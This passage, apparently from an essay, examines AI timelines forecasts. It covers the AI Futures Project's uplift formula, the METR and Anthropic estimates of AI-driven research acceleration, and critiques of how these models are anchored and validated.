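Algorithms and data are also composite trends. Reasoning training was an algorithmic invention, so the one transition in the AI record happened within this component. Researchers have also repeatedly found new ways to produce training data when old sources ran short, and Alexander notes that nobody knows how long they can keep doing it. Splitting the trend into components isolates the problem of the unknown successor but doesn't solve it, so a forecaster still needs Lindy's law or a reference class to guess how long algorithms will keep improving at their recent pace.

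### Putting a number on AI's help

AI's help with research has a clear mechanism, since faster programming and better-chosen experiments should both speed up progress. Its size is hard to measure and its record is very short. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an August revision of the model, use a simple formula for the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, which they call uplift:

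uplift = 1 + (u − 1)·2^(m/D)

Here u is today's uplift, m is the number of months from now and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift at which a company would rather dismiss its programmers than give up AI at 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

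The date depends heavily on the starting value. An experiment by METR suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. Starting from 4, which Anthropic's staff had estimated as their own uplift, moves it to September 2027. The doubling time came largely from surveys in which those staff reported an increase from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, adjusted for reasons to expect slower growth. This component therefore extrapolates an exponential from a shorter record than that of the trend it is meant to explain.

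Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that the full model produced similar dates whether they anchored it to time horizons, uplift or revenue. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the rest of the model is the same for all three anchors.

The forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. With median settings, the December 2025 model moved the forecast for full automation of coding from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mostly because of changes in the modelling rather than new data. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, in late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and to November 2027 in August.

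The largest surprise was METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which tentatively attributed 80 percent of the company's roughly twofold acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this means AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4 percent. They all now expect an AI that surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

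They reached this partly by keeping the model but discarding every simulated future that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date in the rest was February 2027. When they also required a match to an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later. Simple extrapolations, which left out any further speed-up from automation, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Filtering this way is a sound response to a surprise if the structure of the model is right. But an outcome that the model gave less than a 4 percent chance is also evidence against that structure, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled what went wrong.

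The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but not in the computing used for experiments. By one model, doubling the computing for experiments relative to its trend would speed up progress 1.24 times even if AI's contribution did not change. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also want to give them more computing, so productivity and computing probably rose together.

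Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff. He calculates that if AI sped up research work sevenfold, the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40 percent of headcount, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This is a good check on the surveys, but it overcorrects. OpenAI asked people to compare current AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

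The later stages of the model have even less data behind them. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the model by separating one part of research taste from the rest, the ability to judge whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. If AI gets better at this as quickly as at the rest of research taste, the adapted model's date for AI that beats top experts at virtually every task is June 2027. If AI gets better at it a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029. Tadepalli makes the related point that evidence about automating AI research is not evidence that the results will extend to fields where data are harder to collect.

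A forecaster can identify the right drivers of progress and still get the rate wrong. In March 2025 Todd named four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing per answer, and the software that lets models act as agents. All four kept working, but Todd concedes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that his figures for the end of 2026 were too low. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has no set of resolved forecasts to calibrate against and that nobody has independently validated its most influential models.

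When people disagree about a component, they can identify specific measurements that would help resolve the disagreement. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from computing for experiments. Anthropic knows how fast that computing grew in 2026, and publishing the figure would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about whether AI resembles microchips or expert systems.
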